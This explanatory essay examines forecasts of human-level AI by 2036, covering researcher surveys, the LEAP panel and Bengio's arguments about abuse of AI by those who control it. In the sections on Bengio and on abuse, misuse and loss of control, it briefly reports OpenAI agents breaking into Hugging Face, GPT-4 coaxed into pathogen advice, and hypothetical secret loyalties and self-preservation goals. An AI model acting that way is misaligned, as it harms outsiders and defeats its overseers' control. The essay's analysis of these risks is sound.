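# Human-level AI within a decade and the risk of abuse by those who control it

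## What is being predicted and what is feared

Human-level artificial intelligence means software that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as capable people, not just one speciality such as chess. Many AI researchers think engineers could build it within a decade, by the end of 2036. Some of them also fear that a company head, a government or a military command in control of it could use machines that follow orders to seize power, or to hold power so firmly that nobody could take it back.

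A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2030 may trust courts, elections and rival companies to restrain its owners, while someone who thinks it is fifty years off may already worry about what governments do with face recognition. Forecasts and test scores help in estimating the date, but they are little help in guessing what a president or a chief executive would do with such AI.

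### What counts as human-level

The most common label for human-level AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. Definitions vary. Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind current AI, uses a demanding one. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio (2024) requires the system to be at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, excluding problems that require physical action. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, or, as Bengio (2025) put it in *The future of AI*, "superior to all humans".

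Surveys use other terms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked researchers when to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance on a jury. The survey asked separately about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when engineers could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Yet respondents put FAOL decades later, as did respondents in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They may have expected people to keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood,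 whatever machines could do, or they may not have thought the question through.

Confusingly, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses HLMI to mean *human*-level machine intelligence and sets a much lower threshold. Machines need only do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each one.

Much of the job of a community nurse, who visits patients at home, is cognitive: reading notes, spotting drug interactions, deciding who needs a doctor today, and calming worried relatives on the phone. But the nurse also changes dressings and helps people out of bed. Suppose a system with no body does all the cognitive work better than an expert nurse and does as well in other professions. It is AGI by Bengio's definition. It is not HLMI, because it can't change a dressing, and it doesn't meet the definition of FAOL, because it can't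 do the whole job. It fails the 2019 definition if more than a tenth of the economy's work is physical. If the system were given a robot body that changed dressings perfectly at three times a nurse's wages, it would still fall short of HLMI because it would cost more than the nurse.

Real forecasts contain mismatches like this. The forecasting site Metaculus has a four-part definition of AGI that includes robotic skills but no test of long, self-directed work. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict for including robotic skills and too lax for omitting such a test, since a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

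### Laboratory, sale and use

Even if people agree on a definition of human-level AI, its "arrival" could refer to three stages. At first, the company that develops it has it only in the laboratory, where a small staff can use it. The company may then sell it. Wide use comes later, once hospitals, ministries and firms have reorganised their work around it.

The gaps can be long, and a system may never cross them. In April 2026, the White House budget office was still setting up protections so that federal departments could begin using a version of Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had already built, according to JBizNews' *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that already existed in the laboratory and that OpenAI had planned to release in October.

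Grace and colleagues asked when HLMI would be *feasible*, so an early forecast would not be proved wrong if people still worked as nurses in 2036. The effect on jobs and wages depends on wide use. For the fear of abuse, the date when a system first works in the laboratory may matter most, because a controller (a person or body able to decide how a leading system is trained, instructed or used) can use a system without selling it, and outsiders may not know that it exists.

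### Bengio's two concerns

Bengio put the technical and the political worry side by side early on. In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, he posted *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, in which he invited experts to attach probabilities to four statements. He framed each on the assumption that regulation stays much as it is:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
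- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, with goals of its own such as self-preservation.
- D: even if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The chance of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

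The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C comes true, if they are independent. With invented values of 50% each for A and D and 20% each for B and C, the total is 9%. If engineers then solve the alignment problem completely, C drops to zero and the total falls to 5%, all of which comes from people giving bad orders.

At the time, Bengio estimated with 95% confidence that superhuman AI would take 5 to 20 years; before ChatGPT, he would have said 20 to 100. Statement B covered anyone who could get hold of the system. He also warned against adding to an "already unfair concentration of power" in a few companies, but that warning was not part of the formula.

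A year later, in July 2024, Bengio gave much more attention to abuse by the powerful. He wrote that nobody knew how to make AGI or superintelligence behave as its developers intend, and argued that even if someone did, the political institutions to stop humans from abusing it against other humans "would still be missing". He was concerned about companies co-opting their governments, governments oppressing their own people, and nations dominating other nations.

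That October, he reported in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), a paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, that many leading researchers thought AGI could be as little as "a few years or a decade" away, though he allowed that obstacles might delay it by decades. He warned that whoever controlled the first superintelligence might gain enough power through cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop rivals from building one. He wanted safeguards against uses "up to and including a self-coup", in which a sitting leader seizes powers the law does not grant.

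Bengio knows AI as well as anyone, but he has no special authority on how governments fall, and these writings are arguments that contain little evidence about politics. His peers do not all agree with him either. In his *Written Testimony* to the US Senate (July 2023), Bengio listed Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and Geoffrey Hinton, among those who had come to think human-level AI could arrive in anything from a few years to a couple of decades. Although their timelines were close, LeCun publicly disagreed with the warning about human extinction that Bengio and Hinton had signed that spring, as Bengio noted in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*.

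More recently, Bengio has spoken mostly about losing control of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in January he was more hopeful than three years earlier, when he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem. By September, after OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face, he was telling AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology. In the same interview, he called for treaties and "democratic safeguards" and spoke of "values of power sharing" (RTL Today, 2026).

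Yoshua Bengio still worries about political abuse of AI. He named government misuse among three main risks in an interview with the Italian broadcaster Rai (June 2026). In October he published an open letter in *Transformer* (2026) urging safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. He wrote that each American company claims it alone would deploy the technology morally, and he rejected that argument. He also wrote that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that remains under human control, which is the aim of LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025. Achieving that aim would not settle which humans have control.

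### Abuse, misuse and loss of control

The term "AI risk" often covers three different dangers. Abuse is when the people who control a system order it to do harm or train it to serve harmful ends. Misuse is when an outsider gives the harmful order, such as a criminal who tricks a public chatbot. Bengio told the Senate that non-experts had coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice on designing pandemic-grade pathogens. Loss of control is when a system does harm that nobody ordered, as happened on a small scale in the Hugging Face break-in.

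These categories overlap. A thief who copies a model's trained parameters becomes the controller of the copy. An engineer might give a system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its declared purpose, and then sell it to a ministry whose officials believe they control it. A person could also deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself, with the result that nobody controls it.

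The distinction still matters because a measure that reduces one danger can increase another. In the 2023 FAQ, Bengio estimated that cutting access to superhuman AI by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall risk by almost as much. That estimate treats everyone with access as equally dangerous. This makes sense for misuse, since fewer people with access means fewer who would abuse it, but it leaves out the extra power that exclusive access gives to whoever keeps it. Publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can run and modify it (an open-weight release) spreads power more widely, but also spreads the means of attack. In 2024 Bengio proposed keeping the systems in few hands and putting outsiders on the governing bodies of the organisations that build them.

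Alignment is the technical work of getting AI to do what is intended. An aligned AI can still be abused, because it does what the people directing it intend, whether or not their aims are good. Bengio explained this to the Senate by comparing it to a contract, where what the client wants is separate from the contractor's skill in delivering it. A contractor who honours the spirit of every contract will still build a prison for a client who orders one. Better alignment might even make abuse easier, since a would-be dictator has good reason not to arm machines that could turn on him. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) assumes that alignment is solved and still gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

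Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders from anyone, including its owners. That would help, but someone has to choose that training and keep it in place, and a controller who can retrain the system without anyone else's approval can remove the refusals. The safeguard is then only as strong as the institutional rules on who may change the model. Bengio also noted that if the world's politics worked perfectly, solving alignment would not be strictly necessary, because everyone could agree not to build the dangerous systems.

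### The argument in five premises

The fear of abuse rests on five premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI is plausible within a decade | Surveys of researchers, forecasts, measured abilities and their trends, models of AI speeding up AI research |
| Few will control the best systems | Market shares, spending, ownership, the lead over open-weight models |
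| Such systems can replace the human cooperation that power now requires | Political theory, the history of coups, experiments on whether AI agents carry out harmful orders |
| Some controllers would abuse this | History, the recorded conduct of companies and governments, experts' estimates |
| Existing checks may fail | Cases in which laws, courts, staff or rivals did or did not restrain a controller |

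The most advanced AI systems cost billions of dollars to build, so "very few organizations and very few countries will be able to do it", Bengio told CNBC in an interview that Futurism reported. According to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. That share suggests that only a few organizations will control advanced AI but doesn't prove it, because a company that owns the machines does not necessarily decide what its customers do with them.

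The premise about human cooperation matters most, because it is the one that would make AI different from earlier technologies of power. A head of state has always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might refuse an order or mount a challenge. Stead and Hobbs observe that ordinary people have had leverage too, because rulers need them as workers and soldiers. If AI does that work, ordinary people lose that leverage. Bengio makes a related point in his 2024 security paper, that democracy developed in a world where no single person could easily defeat a majority who were able to communicate and coordinate.

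Whether the people who control human-level AI would still need human soldiers depends on how it is defined. AGI in Bengio's sense could plan a coup, write the propaganda and run the ministries, but its owner could still need soldiers because policing a city and guarding a border are partly physical work. Replacing the soldiers too would take something closer to FAOL, or at least good military robots, and either could arrive at a different time from AGI.

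The premises are worded cautiously ("plausible", "some", "may") and support only the conclusion that the danger deserves attention. Estimating how likely it is requires stronger claims. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five together would have a chance of about 33%. But it would be a mistake to multiply five figures from separate experts, because the premises depend on one another. A sudden lead for one laboratory would bring the date forward and also reduce the number of controllers. More controllers would make it more likely that somebody tries to take power but less likely that anyone succeeds.

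How soon human-level AI arrives matters most to the premise about checks. Three years ago, in 2023, Bengio told the Senate that it would be "particularly worrisome" if it arrived within five years, because scientists, regulators and international organisations would most likely need significantly longer to prepare.

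## Large surveys of AI researchers on timing

Most statements about when AI researchers expect human-level AI are based on one survey, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and eight colleagues sent out in October 2023. A journal published the results two years later as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey had 2,778 respondents and was, as far as Grace and her colleagues knew, the largest of AI researchers to date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that it was still the most recent large survey in early 2026.

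The combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. As a group, the researchers did not think either was more likely than not by the end of 2036. The answers better support the weaker claim that most researchers asked about HLMI gave it a real chance by then.

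### Who answered

Grace's team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 in one of six leading outlets: the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI conferences and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

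AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which the team offered $50 to 1,003 people and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money replied at a much higher rate, so the team then offered everybody $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes.

A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size, but the results could be off if the people who did not respond hold different views. Suppose the respondents' average chance of HLMI by some date is 33%. The average for everyone invited would be 22% if the other 85% would have averaged 20%, and 43% if they would have averaged 45%.

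To look for such a difference, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. These gaps matter only if the missing people hold different views on dates, and for the most part they don't seem to. Neither citations nor years in the field made a significant difference to the forecasts, but respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. A sample with its full share of them would probably have produced a slightly earlier date.

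People with strong views about the future of AI may also have been keener to take part. However, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and just 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive. This eases the concern about bias but raises one about expertise, because most respondents had published peer-reviewed machine-learning papers but had not thought very hard about the question.

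The checks have limits. The emails named some of the organisers and linked to their earlier surveys, so a recipient could work out what the survey was about. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both pay for work on AI risk, funded the project. Comparing people's jobs, countries and citation counts also can't show whether people who match on all three hold different opinions.

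### From three answers to one curve

A random half of the respondents who got the HLMI question saw the "fixed-years" form and estimated how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half saw the "fixed-probabilities" form and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Under both forms, each respondent's answers gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

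Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This is a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for how far the curve stretches in time. Every curve in the family starts at zero on the survey date and climbs towards 100%. A computer picks the two numbers that make the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers add up to as little as possible. The last step is to average the curves, year by year:

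F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI is feasible by year t, and n is the number of respondents (1,714 for this question). The headline date of 2047 is the year in which F(t) reaches one half, and it's possible that no respondent named that year.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can't usually pass through three points, so some of the fitted curves don't match the answers people gave. Adamczewski reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) and judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. One respondent had put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Yet when Adamczewski used curves that match all three answers exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

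The averaging has a bigger effect. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2036 at 2%, 10% and 80%, their mean is about 31% but their median is 10%. The survey answers about the early years are similarly skewed, with many low answers and a tail of high ones, so the published curve is above the typical respondent's at first. In later years it is below, because a minority who expect a very long wait pull the mean down. Adamczewski prefers the median, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

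The form of the question makes an even larger difference. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point at 2040, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it at 2057. The forms were assigned at random, so the 17-year difference comes from the wording rather than the respondents. The published figure of 2047 combines both groups, and would have been either 2040 or 2057 if the survey had used only one form.

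Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Question wording can affect ordinary people far more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking. AI researchers are more used to working with probabilities, which may protect them from an effect that large.

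### Why the two questions give dates 69 years apart

The two definitions are too similar to explain the gap between 2047 and 2116. Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they say that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability, a requirement that would have explained a long delay.

The two questions did differ in what came before them. The 774 people who got the FAOL question had first estimated when machines could fully take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77) or healthcare (56). So they reached the FAOL question with a job in mind that they thought hard to automate, quite often their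 own. The people who got the HLMI question did no such exercise, and they were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't claim to know which of these differences mattered.

Averaging the responses widens the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates further. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents who put the probability of FAOL near 0% and another who put it near 100%. Averaging the two groups produces a curve that rises slowly. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, it reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (against the published 2116) and 80% only in 2843. Because the curve is so flat, small changes in opinion can shift the date by many years. Interpolation suggests that a rise of five percentage points would bring the FAOL date forward by about ten years and the HLMI date by less than three. This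 is a reason not to read much into the FAOL date's fall from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 a year later.

But flat curves explain only part of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Before any fitting or averaging, the median answers to the fixed-probabilities form were 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

Another question in the survey helps in choosing between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Respondents said how long they had worked in their part of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the field had covered in that time. If it had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the whole distance would take 25 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years of the HLMI forecast and far from the 93 years of FAOL. This projection assumes a steady pace, although most respondents thought progress in their area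 had sped up. On the other hand, a machine with human-level speech and image recognition still couldn't do everything, and the last few abilities might take much longer than the median one.

The FAOL answers may also deserve more trust, because people who have just pictured the hardest jobs may notice obstacles that others miss. Adamczewski treats the two as versions of one question and pools them with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%.

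Writers rarely quote the pooled figures or the FAOL ones. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The HLMI date, 2047, therefore became known as the researchers' forecast partly because other writers chose to quote it.

### What most of them think about 2036

The HLMI curve passes through 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 30% at the end of 2036. The curve rises faster in the early 2030s than in the 2040s, so the actual value is a little higher, between 30% and 35%.

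That is an average, and a claim about "most researchers" needs the individual answers, which Adamczewski tabulates. For the fixed-years form:

| HLMI feasible within | 15th percentile | Median answer | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (2033) | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 20 years (2043) | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| 40 years (2063) | 10% | 50% | 95% |

So at least half of this group gave HLMI at least a 10% chance by 2033. The median respondent in the other group expected the chance to reach 10% sooner, by 2028. If 10% counts as a real chance, most of the researchers who got this question saw a real chance of HLMI by 2036.

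In both groups, only a minority of respondents considered HLMI more likely than not by 2036. The fixed-years group gave a median probability of 30% for 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, at least half of respondents chose 2043 or later as the date by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving.

It is roughly right to say that most AI researchers see a serious chance of machines taking over every task within a decade, but wrong to say the same of every job (FAOL). The median answer for the chance of FAOL was zero within ten years and 2% within twenty. The fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 40 years before the chance reached 10%. The combined curve reaches 10% by 2037 only because a minority gave much higher figures.

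The curve put roughly 9% of its weight on HLMI arriving before the end of 2026, and it hasn't arrived. Removing that part and rescaling the rest lowers the chance of HLMI by 2036 from about a third to about a quarter. But this calculation accounts only for HLMI not arriving in the three years since the survey. What AI learned to do in those years is a good reason to raise the estimate instead.

HLMI includes physical work, so AGI in Bengio's sense should come no later than HLMI. Taken literally, the survey therefore gives a minimum probability for AGI, and the researchers' figure for AGI by 2036 would be higher than a third.

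It would be a mistake to lean on that, because respondents don't seem to have taken the definition literally.

 

The questionnaire also covered 39 individual tasks, including solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human help. The forecast date for that task was later than the date for HLMI, even though HLMI includes it. Grace and colleagues found the same inconsistency for the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher. Respondents seem to have answered the HLMI question from a general sense of when AI will become very good.

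The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance within thirty years.

### Earlier surveys

AI Impacts had put nearly identical questions to researchers in 2016 and 2022. The dates from the three rounds are these:

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
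|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The date by which surveyed researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving barely changed for six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues found that 2023 respondents from the two conferences used in 2022 gave almost the same HLMI date as those from the four added outlets, which suggests that the wider sample did not cause the drop. The drop also appears in answers to the fixed-probabilities form alone, where it is far too large to be due to chance.

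Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. Across the 32 tasks in both rounds, the average date became one year earlier. Researchers seem to have changed their minds more about human-level AI than about the steps towards it. The estimate for human-level AI is now three years old, and because it shifted by thirteen years in fourteen months, it could shift as far again in either direction.

A separate team ran the 2019 survey, in which 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that newly contacted participants gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. That date was nearly the same as in the 2016 survey even though the threshold for HLMI was much lower, which is more evidence that respondents pay little attention to the exact definition. In the same survey, three years before ChatGPT was released, people who had also taken part in 2016 moved their combined date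 from 2062 to 2076.

Older surveys were smaller and often sampled unrepresentative groups. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which the group has kept adding to, lists twenty of them, going back to 1972. That year Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists, and their median estimate for human-level AI was fifty years away, or 2022. Twelve of the surveys asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and their medians range from 2035 to 2074. The earliest dates come largely from people who attended AGI conferences or worked on building AGI, and who had presumably chosen that work because they thought it could succeed. But experts don't always give earlier dates than non-experts. In a 2017 survey, the AI experts said 2061 and the non-experts said 2039.

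### Since October 2023

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, asked researchers whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The question didn't specify a date, though sceptics often cite the result as evidence against early AGI. A researcher who answered "very unlikely" could still expect a new method to produce AGI by 2032, while one who believed scaling would work might think it will take forty years. People also disagree about what counts as a "current approach", since today's systems combine larger models with newer training methods.

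In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement which says that the world's leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In a comment beside the statement, Shengjia Zhao wrote that the laboratories are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. These people's opinions are valuable because they see unreleased systems that academics don't. But they chose to sign, and nobody knows what their colleagues who didn't sign would say. Their employers also benefit when investors believe that human-level AI is near.

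Newer surveys have mostly asked about worries and policy. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and concluded that the field is not, on the whole, concerned about an existential threat. That finding is compatible with human-level AI arriving early or late. The 2023 survey also asked about worries, and 73% of respondents rated authoritarian rulers' use of AI to control their populations a substantial or extreme concern.

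*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The closest question from 2023 asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. Only 35% chose a slower pace, and 38% chose a faster one. The wording differs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that researchers have become considerably more nervous. They may be nervous because they think human-level AI is closer or because existing systems are misbehaving, and a preference for slowing down doesn't show which. Smaller panels that question the same experts repeatedly, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), can better track changes in when those experts expect human-level AI.

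## Forecasting panels, specialist groups and individual forecasts

The 2023 survey questioned thousands of researchers once, whereas the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same few hundred people every month, with new questions and occasionally a repeated one. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, started the panel in June 2025. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project.

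### Who sits on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, aiming for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. The panel includes highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. Many of them do not build AI. Of the 277 experts who answered the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, compared with about 16 minutes for the 2023 survey, and many wrote out their reasons.

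The panel also has about sixty superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the others did very well on a public forecasting site. They are a useful check on the experts, because AI scientists know the technology but may have no forecasting record and may overrate their field's importance. However, the superforecasters earned their records on geopolitical questions that have already been settled, which is weaker evidence of skill at dating an invention decades away. In the first three waves the two groups mostly agreed, and where they differed the experts tended to expect more progress. More than a thousand members of the public answer the same questions.

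LEAP can compare each person's answers over time, so it can distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who responded. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, in spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, as did the superforecasters', from 7.50 to 7.89.

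### When the panel expects AGI

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with how people performed in 2025, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

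A system that did 95% of a tax lawyer's work better than nine in ten tax lawyers would meet the standard for that occupation, unless it cost six times as much as the lawyer. To count as AGI, it would also have to meet the standard for every other desk job. A footnote to the results sets a harder test, describing AGI as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks.

The panellists forecast whether more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, rather than whether AGI would exist. The median expert gave an 80% probability of such agreement. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 (median year), with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

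It is easy to misread 2050 as the date by which AGI is as likely as not. Those years apply only if the panel comes to agree on AGI this century, so the chances have to be multiplied by 80%:

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065 reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

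These figures are approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI arriving this century at 80%, 100% and 60%. They put the chance of it arriving by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 30%, 50% and 90% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 24%, 50% and 54%, with a median of 50%. Multiplying each expert's answers first and then taking the median gives the accurate figure.

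The panel's overall chance for the end of 2036 must be somewhat below 20%. The 2023 survey implied about a third for HLMI, even though HLMI includes physical work. Much of that difference arises because the one-third figure is a mean. The survey's median answers to the fixed-years form work out at about 16%, which is not far from the panel's median.

LEAP's question also adds some delay, because a system might exist for years before most panellists agree that it meets the definition. AGI that a laboratory developed and kept for its own use would not count under the definition at all.

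The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier median year, 2047. All these answers are now seven months old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which was about dangers, including democracies sliding into authoritarianism. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, which closed on 7 July and was about health, wealth and happiness.

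### The dispute over "rapid progress"

An earlier LEAP result, from the first wave, became well known in an incorrect form. Panellists read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. The panellists then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

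The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported these answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

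A panellist's estimate of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" can be far from her own probability of rapid progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%. Under the same assumptions, an answer of 23% would mean that she gave rapid progress a 19% chance. If she instead expected those shares to be 90% and 20%, the same answer would mean a chance of only 4%. Readers therefore can't work out the experts' probabilities without knowing how they expected one another to choose.

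The institute accepted the point and had changed the wording by 2 December 2025. The corrected wording is that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The pseudonymous writer titotal, who had helped to persuade the institute, published a full account of the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Connacher Murphy, the first-named author of the panel's report, explained that the question was asked this way because letting the panel settle the answer later allows the organisers to reward accurate forecasts, even on something as hard to measure as "rapid progress". Wave 8 also relies on the panel's later verdict, but panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree, so the 80% is a probability.

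The new wording did not address another of Bouchard's objections, which was that the slow scenario was so advanced that it could anchor respondents, making them expect more progress than they otherwise would. Murphy replied that "best match" also covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Murphy may be right, but the institute asked only one version of the question, so it is impossible to tell from the answers how much the choice of scenarios affected them.

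### Groups that expect it sooner

Three other groups give much earlier dates than LEAP's experts:

| Group | When they answered | What they forecast | Median date for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 421 volunteers in an online forecasting survey | Around the start of 2025 | HLMI | 2030 |
| 111 US national security professionals | April to July 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
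| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Full automation of over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| LEAP's experts | April to May 2026 | A majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | About 2057 |

The volunteers answered a survey that the website AI Digest ran with the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and endangers humanity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes the volunteers as mostly junior. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X.

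It isn't clear what the volunteers were forecasting. Epoch says HLMI meant the same as in the 2023 survey, which seems to include robotics. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says it meant being better than humans at every *cognitive* task. If Epoch is right, the volunteers were forecasting something considerably harder to achieve.

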